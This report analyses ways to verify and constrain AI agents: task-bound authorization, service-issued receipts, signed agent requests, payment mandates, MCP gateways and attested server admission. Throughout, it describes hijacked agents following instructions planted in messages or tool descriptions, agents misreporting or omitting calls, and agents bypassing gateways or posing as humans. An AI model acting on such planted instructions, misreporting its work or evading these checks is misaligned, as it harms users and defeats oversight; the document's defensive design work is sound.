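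| Wording of the tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Off-task calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Rewritten to state every detail | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

The 29 tasks that failed as originally worded left out a detail or referred to another document. In one, the agent had to invite a new colleague to Slack using details in a message from Bob. The rewritten version gave the colleague's name, email address and channels. In practice, the agent would have to read Bob's message, fill in the details and ask the user to sign the new text. If an attacker had altered the message, the user would have to notice the wrong address before signing.

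The server refers a "stopped" call to the user, who may still approve it. PAuth should at least send users fewer approval requests than a system that requests approval for every call. Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five.

The off-task calls came from the researchers, not from attackers who had studied PAuth and were trying to get around it. Sharma and colleagues argue that a translation error would seldom let an attack through, because the faulty rule would have to match the attacker's account number or amount by chance. This argument is persuasive for attacks but less so for honest misunderstandings, because an agent and a server that use the same language model may misread an instruction in the same way and agree on the wrong action.

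Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038, depending on the model and the type of task, and each server pays separately. The meeting example has three servers, so it would cost between $0.006 and $0.114 in total. Each service also sees the whole task, so the booking company would learn about the client meeting and the emails, which MCP's design otherwise keeps from it.

### When one service needs another's signature

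Each server can choose whether to use PAuth. Sharma and colleagues state that those that don't participate "simply operate without authorization enforcement". Such a server may still check OAuth tokens, but it doesn't compare the agent's calls with the task. If the calendar company didn't use PAuth, a hijacked agent could move every event in the calendar.

Chase gets the full benefit of PAuth on its own if the task says "pay Citi $300". If the amount depends on the Citi balance, Chase needs an envelope from Citi. If Citi hasn't adopted PAuth, Chase has no verified balance and must refuse the payment or ask the user. The first banks to adopt PAuth would therefore interrupt their customers more often than later ones, and customers might blame the careful bank.

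This dependence is stricter when agents pass work along a chain. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Ziling Zhou (2026) proposes certificates that contain a fingerprint of an agent's complete set of tools. A service refuses an agent whose tools no longer match its certificate, so an agent that acquires a web browser needs new approval from a person or organisation. Zhou also proves that one agent whose work nobody can verify prevents verification of every later agent in the chain. Path validation in internet routing has the same weakness.

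By contrast, a service can use OpenPort without waiting for anyone else. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpoint that a service's operator puts in front of its own application. By default, it turns each change that an agent requests into a draft for a person to approve. If the agent tried to delete the dentist's appointment, the calendar would keep it until somebody approved the deletion. An optional feature also checks that the appointment hasn't changed between the request and the approval. This protects the calendar company's own data but gives the user no protection at the other two services.

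### Receipts from the service that was called

A user who wants to know what an agent did usually relies on records kept by the agent or the company that runs it. A compromised agent can leave things out of those records. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that receives a call writes the record:

1. The agent's token contains a public encryption key that belongs to the agent's owner, the person or organisation that deployed it.
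2. The service verifies the token, then carries out the action or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the time, the type of action, the result, and fingerprints of the request and response. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs it.
4. The service publishes the encrypted receipt in a public log similar to those used for website certificates.
5. The owner searches the log for receipts that belong to the token, verifies the signatures and decrypts the contents.

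The agent can't forge a receipt because it never holds the service's signing key. If the agent moved the meeting, deleted the dentist's appointment and reported only the move, the receipts would show two calls to the calendar. They might not show that one was a deletion, because a basic receipt contains only a fingerprint of each request. To find out, the owner would need a copy of the request, or the service would have to add that detail to the receipt.

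A receipt may let the owner discover an unauthorized deletion afterwards, which is hard without a record from the service, but it doesn't prevent the deletion. It also doesn't prove that the service checked the token's scope, since a service that skips that check can sign an accurate receipt for an action it should have refused.

Figuera measured a median of about 0.45 milliseconds of processing per receipt on a laptop. A service that handled 1,000 calls a second would therefore use a little under half of one processor core on receipts. The measurement excludes sending receipts to a real public log, which the service can do in the background after answering the agent. Each signed receipt takes up less than half a kilobyte.

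Processing time is therefore unlikely to stop services from joining. They would also have to protect a signing key, register their identity and accept some loss of privacy. The log publicly shows which service signed each receipt, so a competitor could estimate how many agents use the booking company by counting its receipts.

Figuera writes that adoption in 2026 "is zero" and that services currently have no reason to change this. He suggests three possible incentives:

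- **Regulation.** The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs, and their deployers must retain them for six months. Regulators could specify receipts as the format. But these duties fall on the people who build and run AI systems, so a law would have to go further to bind the calendar company.
- **Payment.** Agent payment systems could pay only those services that issue receipts. This would give a shop a strong reason to join, but not a service that the agent uses without paying per call.
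- **Reputation.** Services with receipts might attract more customers or charge more. Owners would first have to value receipts enough to pay for them, and Figuera expects this to be slow.

### Why a missing receipt proves little

Suppose the agent reports that it emailed the guests, but the owner finds no receipt from the email service. The agent may have lied, or the service may not issue receipts. The receipt may also have gone to another log, or the log the owner checked may have failed to return it.

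How much the owner should worry depends on how many services issue receipts. Suppose the owner initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent never made the call, and knows nothing about this particular service. Suppose also that when an agent calls a participating service, the owner can find a receipt 99% of the time.

| Share of services that issue receipts | Chance that the agent never made the call, given no receipt |
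|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 92% |

At today's level of adoption, the owner can't infer anything from the missing receipt. If the owner knew that the email service issued a receipt for every call, the last row would apply even if no other service had joined. Owners could use Sello's register of services and their keys to see which services have joined, but a listed service might not issue a receipt every time.

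An owner may also want to rule out calls that the agent didn't report, but an attacker can use services that issue no receipts. Even at a participating service, a log could return ten valid receipts and withhold another ten, and the owner's checks on the first ten would all pass. Figuera acknowledges both problems. He suggests that selected services could send the owner regular signals, so that a missing signal would be suspicious, but he hasn't built this.

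If the owner finds a receipt, it is good evidence no matter how many other services take part. So the first service to join would give its customers something useful, though the service itself would gain little.

### Signed requests from web agents

Many agents use websites through a browser, as a person would, so the site may not know that an agent is visiting. The site can read the name that the browser sends to identify which company's agent it is, but anybody can copy that name. Network addresses are also unreliable because cloud providers share them among customers and reassign them.

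Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, lets an agent sign its requests. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adopted it as a working draft in September 2026. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the current version. The agent's operator publishes a public key on its website. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and adds headers containing the signature, a list of the parts of the request it covers, and the address of the public key. The website receiving the request fetches the key from that address and verifies the signature.

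A valid signature shows that somebody with a key published at that address signed the message. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't show whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A booking site that recognises the agent must still check that the user has permission to change the booking.

The signature may cover only the website's name, the address of the key and the period when the signature is valid. Anyone who intercepts a request signed this way can attach its signature to a different request to the same site until the signature expires. Operators can also sign the page address and the type of request, but the draft doesn't require this. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it doesn't check whether somebody has used a signature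 before.

A website can also do the check incorrectly. Suppose an attacker publishes a key on their own site, and a booking site stores it after an earlier visit. The attacker then sends a request that names a well-known AI company's address but uses the attacker's key. If the booking site searches its stored keys without confirming which address supplied them, it finds a match and attributes the request to the AI company. The company can't prevent this, because the booking site never fetches the company's keys. The draft therefore requires sites to store each key with the address that supplied it.

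A website that doesn't check the extra headers handles the request as before, so an impostor can still use the AI company's name there.

### Who signs and who checks

Several large companies already use Web Bot Auth. The table combines Rijo's account with *Web Bot Auth directory*, a summary by the software vendor Lumar, and *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026).

| Company | What it does |
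|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signs requests from ChatGPT's agent |
| Amazon | Signs browser requests by default in its AgentCore service |
| Google | Signs some requests as an experiment |
| Meta | Has signed some requests since about 12 October 2026, without announcing it |
| Cloudflare | Verifies signatures across its network |
| Vercel and Akamai | Verify signatures |
| DataDome | Verifies signatures for its customers |

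None of these sources gives the number of websites that verify signatures or the share of agent requests that are signed. Jérôme Segura, a researcher at DataDome, saw only "a relatively small number" of signed requests from Meta and gave no figure. Google advises websites to keep network address checks as their main method and use signatures in addition. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Web Bot Auth* (2026) reports that Google was testing signatures with only some of its agents.

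Cloudflare handles traffic for so many of the popular sites in Helme's crawl that it could verify signatures for a large part of the web without any work by their operators. But verification has no effect unless Cloudflare or the operator treats signed and unsigned requests differently.

Cloudflare has given bot makers a reason to use the new signatures by promising, in a guide to them, to review signed bots sooner for its list of verified bots. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a separate category, also requiring signatures, for agents that act for individual users. Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents, compares a signature to a passport and says its usefulness depends on how many parties accept and validate it.

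Websites have a more direct reason to verify signatures than to issue receipts. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports Cloudflare's view that nearly all the problems agents cause fall on websites. A site can see the agent but not the person using it, so if one user causes trouble, the site may have to block everyone who uses that agent. A new "Hashed User ID" lets the site act against a single account instead. Cloudflare sells bot management, so it benefits if sites accept its argument.

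Slides from an IETF meeting describe the interests of users, agents and websites as "aligned", since sites want customers and agents can bring them. That may be true of a shop, but checking an agent's name helps the shop recognise visitors and manage its traffic, and does little to enforce a user's instruction that the agent may look at prices but not buy.

Websites also can never refuse every unsigned request, because people's browsers don't sign theirs. An agent that expects to be blocked can therefore leave out its signature and pose as a person. The move from HTTP to HTTPS was different, because browsers could start warning about every plain HTTP site once few were left.

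*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a consultant's briefing for businesses and public services, recommends turning away declared agents that have no valid signature. It also warns that an agent working inside a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer, so it advises services to limit the actions themselves, with spending caps, a fresh confirmation before any serious action, and a way to undo mistakes. These limits apply to people and agents alike, so they work even when the service can't tell who is asking.

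### Approvals for payments

Payment systems can offer stronger protection than most services because several companies handle each purchase and any of them can stop it. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, with support from more than 60 organisations. The protocol uses signed approvals called mandates.

If the user is present, the shop signs the contents and price of the basket, and the user approves them on a trusted screen and signs too. If the user is away, the agent relies on an instruction the user signed earlier, such as permission to buy a pair of running shoes for up to $80. The card network and the bank that issued the card also receive a separate mandate showing that an agent was involved. The companies handling the payment can verify the signatures and compare the purchase with what the user approved.

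Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, focuses on checks made by the shop. It uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth, but the signature also covers the page address and a single-use value. A label shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The shop checks the signature against the agent's registered key, confirms that the request is recent and refuses a repeated value. These extra requirements prevent the reuse that a minimal Web Bot Auth signature allows.

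Neither protocol controls a shop that ignores it. If the agent has the user's card number and the shop accepts an ordinary card payment, the agent can buy shoes for $200, and no one compares the price with the $80 limit. The bank that issued the card could still refuse the payment if it knew the card was for agents only and required a mandate with every payment. One bank could then protect its customers at many shops, including those that had made no changes.

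Support from 60 organisations doesn't show how many of them check mandates. Agent payments are also still new, and Rijo lists the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands as a milestone. There is much better evidence on how card networks persuaded shops to adopt an earlier security check.

### When the card networks moved the losses

Until 2015, most American card payments in shops relied on a magnetic stripe, which criminals could copy onto a counterfeit card. A chip produces a different code for each payment, which a copied stripe can't do. But chips helped only if the bank put one in the card and the shop had a terminal that could read it. When someone used a counterfeit card in a shop, the bank that issued the real card usually bore the loss, so shops had little reason to buy new terminals.

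The card networks changed this on 1 October 2015. Visa had announced its plan four years earlier.

| Real card | Shop's terminal | Who usually paid for a counterfeit after the change |
|---|---|---|
| No chip | Any | The card's bank |
| Chip | Couldn't read chips | The shop, through its own bank |
| Chip | Could read chips | The card's bank |

The networks let shops keep taking cards on their old terminals, but those shops now risked having to cover losses from counterfeit cards. This is close to the negligence rule that Varian recommended.

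Adoption rose quickly. By Visa's count, the number of American shops accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to about 2.7 million, or 59% of the total, in December 2017. Visa also reported that counterfeit losses at shops that had upgraded fell by 76% between December 2015 and December 2017. Still, about two-fifths of shops hadn't upgraded more than two years after the change, despite the four years' notice. Because pumps were expensive to replace, the networks first gave petrol stations until 2017 and eventually extended the deadline to April 2021.

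Fraud also moved to payments that the chip didn't protect. A buyer who types a card number into a website doesn't use the chip at all. The Federal Reserve's payments study estimated these losses for the United States:

| Type of card fraud | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote, including online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion |

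In-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion, while remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion. Online shopping was already growing, so the chip didn't cause all of that increase. But total losses rose in the first full year after the change, even though the chip worked well where shops used it.

### Could liability make services check agents?

The card networks had several advantages that would be hard to reproduce for agents. Each payment message recorded whether the terminal had read a chip, so the networks could tell which side had failed to support chips. Their contracts also bound every shop through its bank, and each fraud involved a definite sum of money.

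The services in the meeting example have no common contract of this kind. If a thief uses a stolen token to read the user's email, nobody outside the email company can easily tell whether the company skipped a check, and the loss is hard to price. A court or a large customer could still hold the company responsible, but would first need evidence. Sello's receipts could provide some by showing that a service carried out a call after the token had expired or the owner had withdrawn permission, but this would give a careless service one more reason not to issue receipts.

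Agent payments are a better fit. A card network could hold a shop liable for the loss if it ignores an agent's signature, and hold the card's bank liable if the shop checked the signature properly. Shops already often bear the loss from online card fraud, so relieving those that verify of that loss could work better than adding a new penalty. This resembles Figuera's idea of tying receipts to payment, which has the closest precedent of his three incentives.

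Such a rule would protect purchases but leave the calendar, the email service and other services that take no payment unchanged. The shift of card fraud to the internet suggests that some attackers would then target those services.

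## Gateways and clients that refuse unverified services

An employer can check its agent's requests before they leave, even if the calendar company hasn't started checking tokens. It does this by sending them through a gateway, a checkpoint it runs between the agent and the services. An AI application can also check a server's credentials before connecting and refuse to connect if they are missing. Both designs can protect the employer from the first day, even if no other customer adopts them, but neither controls what a service does with requests from anyone else.

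### One request through a gateway

When the agent in the meeting example moves Thursday's event, it calls the gateway instead of the calendar's MCP server. A typical gateway then works roughly as follows:

1. It identifies the agent, for example by a credential that the employer issued to that agent alone.
2. It compares the call with the employer's policy. The policy might let this agent read and move events during working hours but not delete them.
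3. If the policy permits the call, the gateway attaches a token that works only at the calendar server, covers only reading and moving, and expires within minutes.
4. It logs the agent, the tool, the details of the call and the decision.
5. It forwards a permitted call to the calendar server. If the policy forbids the call, the calendar company receives nothing.

The agent never holds the calendar token, so an intruder can't steal it from the agent. Some gateways instead forward a token that the agent supplies, and Microsoft's gateway can do either.

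Ordinary software makes the decision in step 2, so a prompt injection can't override it. When Microsoft tested an agent protected only by written safety instructions, more than a quarter of 45 adversarial prompts made it break policy. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released as a preview, instead applies fixed rules to each call, typically in less than a millisecond.

The toolkit checks each call separately. If an agent reads a client list with one permitted call and emails it to a stranger with another, the toolkit doesn't yet recognize that the calls are related. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting such combinations as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. A gateway is a natural place to enforce these limits because neither the calendar company nor the email service receives both calls.

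### Two hops to the booking company

Suppose the agent asks to change booking 7716 to a larger room. The gateway sends the call to the booking tool's MCP server, which an outside developer runs. That server then calls the booking company's API with its own credential. The gateway can take over some of the six checks for the employer's agent, but the services still have to do the rest.

| Check | What the gateway can do for its own agent | What only the services can do |
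|---|---|---|
| Genuine token | Get the token directly from the issuer | Refuse forged tokens from other callers |
| Audience | Send each token only to the right server | Refuse tokens meant for other services |
| Permitted action | Refuse a forbidden call | Refuse forbidden calls that bypass the gateway |
| Right customer | Very little, since it has no booking records | Confirm who owns booking 7716 |
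| Expiry and revocation | Stop sending requests at once | Refuse a stolen copy of the token |
| Right sender | Identify the agent and keep the token away from it | Demand proof from whoever presents the token |

The gateway helps most clearly with revocation. If the user withdraws permission at 10:00, the gateway can stop the agent's next request, even if the server would have accepted the token until evening. It can't help when another customer's agent sends a request naming booking 7716, because that request never passes through the employer's gateway. Only the booking company, or the MCP server acting for it, can detect that the booking belongs to somebody else.

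The gateway also can't monitor the second hop. It records the outgoing "change booking" request and the success message that comes back. If the MCP server also copies the guest list to another company, the gateway's log still shows a single permitted call.

A server that accepts anyone remains open after its customers install gateways. Strangers could have queried the open customer-records server that Zhou and colleagues found even if the company behind it had sent its own agents through a gateway. The company could have prevented this by making the server accept connections only from the gateway. An employer can do this with servers it runs itself, but a vendor's server also has to accept connections from the vendor's other customers.

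### What the NSA and Microsoft recommend

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) advises organisations that use MCP to put a filtering proxy on outgoing connections, mainly to prevent data leaks. The proxy permits only listed addresses and methods, so it can keep an agent away from an unknown server. But a list of addresses can't distinguish a call that moves an event from one that deletes it if both go to the same address. Some newer proxies can read MCP calls, but the NSA advises caution with them because they "remain limited and are still maturing".

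Most of the NSA's other recommendations concern the tools. It advises developers to check the inputs of every tool call against the expected format, range and context, and to restrict each tool to the files and networks it needs. It also advises organisations to keep an inventory of their MCP servers and to scan their own networks for servers that accept connections from anyone.

Dhamsania (2026) writes in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that Microsoft and the NSA independently concluded that identity, permissions and logging should move into a layer in front of every server. This fairly describes Microsoft's advice, but the NSA presents a proxy as one precaution among many.

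In an account of how it uses MCP internally, Microsoft recommends putting every remote server behind a gateway. Microsoft's developers choose servers from a vetted list. Before a server is listed, its owner declares what it does, which data it touches and how callers identify themselves, and reviewers then test it. When an agent connects to a server, it compares the server's tool descriptions with the approved version and blocks the call if they have changed. Staff can also cut off a server at the gateway or in the application.

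Comparing a tool's description with the approved version helps only if the approved version contained no malicious instructions. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026) reports Microsoft's warning that attackers can plant instructions in tool descriptions and get an agent to leak data through calls the employer has approved.

Microsoft is still "working toward" complete logs of tool calls and automatic detection of unknown servers. Its account of the system includes no figures for attacks stopped, and the company sells the kind of gateway it recommends.

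Microsoft's *Deploy protected APIs behind gateways* also tells developers to validate tokens in the API even if the gateway has already done so, because somebody may change the gateway's configuration and a thief may reuse a token. In one of the guide's sample configurations, the gateway adds a line to each request stating that it has validated the token. An API that relied only on this line would also accept a request from anybody who reached it directly and added the same line.

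Microsoft's guide *Secure a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server with Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) requires the server itself to verify every token and the caller's permission before running a tool.

The same guide describes an earlier refusal, at the issuer. Entra ID creates a token only if the server address in the client's request exactly matches a registered one. Even an extra slash at the end makes the request fail. This prevents an agent from getting a token for an unregistered server, but it doesn't stop the agent from connecting to a server that doesn't require one.

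### Requests that go around the gateway

Microsoft's *Govern MCP tools by using an AI gateway (preview)* lists several ways for requests to bypass the gateway in Foundry, the company's platform for building agents. Tools added before the gateway was connected keep calling their servers directly until someone re-creates them. Tools added in code and tools that use Foundry's managed OAuth also bypass it. An administrator has to check the address in a tool's settings to find out which route it takes.

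Employees can create other routes. Microsoft warns that software engineers can easily connect an AI coding assistant to an MCP server that their employer hasn't approved. The employer can block these connections at the network, and a Microsoft reference design pairs the gateway with a firewall to do this. Blocking them is harder when the agent runs on an employee's laptop at home or in an AI company's cloud.

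Closing routes around the gateway may do more good than improving its rules. Suppose an employer's agents attempt 1,000 forbidden requests. The gateway receives 900 and stops 99% of them, so 9 get through. The other 100 never reach it. Perfect rules would stop the 9, whereas sending the other 100 through the existing gateway would stop about 99.

### Servers that must show a signed credential

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes an addition to MCP that has the AI application decide whether to use a server before it makes the first tool call. According to Metere, Enclawed, a company with a security-focused agent platform, already uses it.

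Each server publishes a small signed file that names its publisher and states how sensitive the data it handles may be, on a scale such as public, internal, confidential and restricted. The application then takes these steps:

1. It fetches the file from the server's address and confirms that the file describes an MCP server.
2. It looks up the signer's key in its own list of trusted keys. The key must be current, and its owner must have authority to vouch for the stated level.
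3. It verifies the signature.
4. It confirms that the level is high enough for the task. If the file lists the addresses it covers, the server's address must be among them.
5. Before each tool call, it repeats these checks and confirms that the operator has put that tool on the list for that server.

A hospital's agent could refuse to send patient records to a server whose file covers only internal business data. The strict version of Enclawed's software blocks the connection after any failure, while the open version only warns the operator and lets them continue.

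Metere developed the system because Enclawed wanted its agent to use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive, which don't publish such a file. Enclawed therefore supplies a "bridge", a signed extension that names the server and the tools the agent may use. The application relies on the bridge instead of checking for Google's file. The agent can then search mail and write drafts, but if it follows an instruction in a malicious email to call a tool that deletes everything, the application refuses the call before contacting Google. The bridge avoids the adoption problem because Enclawed vouches for a server that hasn't joined, and the protection then comes mainly from the list of permitted tools.

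Metere's 48 automated tests, which used simulated servers, all passed. In the adversarial tests, the application refused 31 disguised tool names and 12 faulty credentials, and accepted two valid credentials. These tests had exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which didn't enforce the list of addresses a credential covered.

Metere then used a language model, Llama 3.2, to generate attacks, and the application refused all 27,025 different tool names and all 14,378 forged credentials. A few hundred attempts would have been nearly as informative, because the application rejects every name that doesn't exactly match a short list, and the model had no trusted key to sign with. In a more useful test, on Google's live Gmail server, the application forwarded a permitted call and blocked a forbidden one before it reached Google.

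A client still learns little about a server's own checks from a valid credential. The file gives a sensitivity level, but the proposal doesn't specify any examination that a server must pass before somebody signs the file. A booking server that ignores scopes could therefore hold a valid one. Metere also acknowledges that the system doesn't stop an admitted server from misusing a permitted tool and has no online way to revoke a compromised signing key.

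Metere wants the MCP maintainers to adopt a single format, arguing that if every company invents its own, the ecosystem's security ceiling is "set by its least-attested member". This is a reasonable argument for a shared format, because a server could then publish one file for every application, but it overstates the weakest-link effect. An application in strict mode doesn't become less safe because some server has no credential, since it won't use that server. The least-attested server matters to applications that accept it anyway. It can also endanger their other services, for instance if the agent reads a malicious answer from it and acts on that answer in the user's mailbox.

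### A central register of tools

*Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (Narajala, Huang and Habler, 2025) proposes a registry that an organisation runs for its own agents. The registry is meant to prevent tool squatting, in which somebody registers a fake tool or misdescribes a real one to mislead agents. An administrator has to register every agent and tool. When an agent wants to use a tool, the registry checks the organisation's policy and issues a short-lived credential for that tool. It also gives each tool a trust score, which falls if the software is out of date or has known vulnerabilities, and a policy can set a minimum score.

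Unlike Metere's design, the registry doesn't need servers to publish anything. But each organisation has to examine the tools itself, whereas in Metere's design any application that trusts the signer could use the same signed file.

Narajala and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The registry is a single point of failure. Administrators have to approve everything, so they may become a bottleneck, and the registry's security depends on how carefully they review each request. An approved tool may still have a vulnerability, and an intruder may take over a trusted agent. The design also assumes that the administrator is trustworthy, although one of the paper's two attack examples is an administrator who registers a malicious server. Requiring two people to approve each registration, which the paper mentions as an option, would reduce that risk.

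Narajala and colleagues didn't test the registry against attacks, and they left the formula for the trust score to later work. As they describe it, the score mainly reflects how well developers maintain the software, so an up-to-date server that never checks scopes could still score highly.

### One place to repair and one place to fail

Dhamsania argues for gateways mainly because their rules are the same for every server, whereas the quality of separate checks depends on each developer. If an employer discovers that its agents can delete events, it can correct one policy instead of asking several companies to change their software. It can also stop using a careless service immediately. The argument is strong for an employer that has many vendors and little influence over them.

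A mistake in a central policy also applies everywhere at once, like a fault in a library that several services share. Theft of stored credentials is a greater danger. Microsoft describes a credential manager that centrally stores access to GitHub and to ServiceNow, where companies track incidents. An intruder who took over such a gateway would have stored access to many systems, much as the Drift attackers did. Services that still checked scopes would limit the damage, but those that left all checking to the gateway would have no defence.

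Short-lived tokens don't fully solve this problem, because an intruder who controls the gateway can request new ones. The employer can reduce the risk by giving each group of agents its own gateway, though it then has more policies to maintain.

A gateway also brings together information that MCP is designed to keep separate, since its operator may be able to see both the user's bookings and email. Microsoft says its logs leave out sensitive content by default.

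Whoever keeps the list of approved servers decides which companies the agents can deal with. When an employer keeps the list for its own agents, this is much like choosing suppliers. If a few AI companies kept the list for everybody, they could use it to favour their own services, and a small developer whose server they rejected might have no other way to reach the agents.

### Could AI applications refuse servers as browsers do?

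Browsers could refuse old versions of TLS because they could see which version a site offered. MCP clients must also refuse a few things they can see, such as an issuer that doesn't list PKCE support or a login response with the wrong issuer. But these rules apply only to logins, so an application may still connect to a server that has no login. Microsoft's Foundry gateway also accepts such servers.

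Some organisations set stricter rules for themselves. Inside Microsoft, people building agents in Copilot Studio can use Microsoft's own verified servers in developer environments. Riskier connections require a different environment, a responsible owner, and security and privacy reviews. These restrictions rely on a reviewed list because the application can't judge an unknown server's token checks when it connects.

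An AI application could go further and refuse every server that doesn't use OAuth. This would have excluded about 70% of the servers in the survey by Zhou and colleagues. Users would probably miss far fewer, because many of the open servers looked like tests. But some of the excluded servers require a fixed key, which may be adequate protection for a small internal tool. Others may offer public information, such as weather forecasts, for which a login adds little. An application could exempt servers that only provide public data, but it would need a review to identify them, because an operator can falsely describe a server as harmless.

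Requiring OAuth also wouldn't show whether the server checks the tokens. An application could find some missing checks by sending requests that should fail, and could refuse to use the server if it answered any of them as usual. To test whether the server checks which service a token is meant for, the issuer could supply a token for a service that doesn't exist, so that a dishonest server would gain nothing by keeping it.

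Microsoft already automates a related test for sign-ins. Its IMPOSTR tool tries to sign in to applications from an outside tenant and flags those that seem to let it in for a person to investigate (Microsoft, 2025). Similar tests by AI applications could catch honest mistakes at many servers. However, a dishonest operator might set up a server to recognise the tests and pass them, and the tests wouldn't show whether the API behind the server makes its own checks. Some vendors might also object to the extra requests or treat them as an attack.

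If only one AI company refused unverified servers, it could lose customers, because people who needed a blocked booking tool could switch to an application that allowed it. The makers of the main applications could avoid this by announcing a common date for refusing such servers, as the browser makers did. An operating system could also apply one rule to many applications on the same computer. *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (Microsoft, 2025) announced an early preview of MCP support in Windows 11, which might let Microsoft apply such a rule, though not to agents that run in the cloud.

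For now, a warning would be easier to introduce than a ban. An application could ask for confirmation before sending private data to a server that failed a test, and start refusing once few such servers were left. Users would then lose some unmaintained tools. They might also lose servers they had written themselves, unless applications exempted servers on the user's own computer, much as Chrome exempts private addresses from its HTTP warning.
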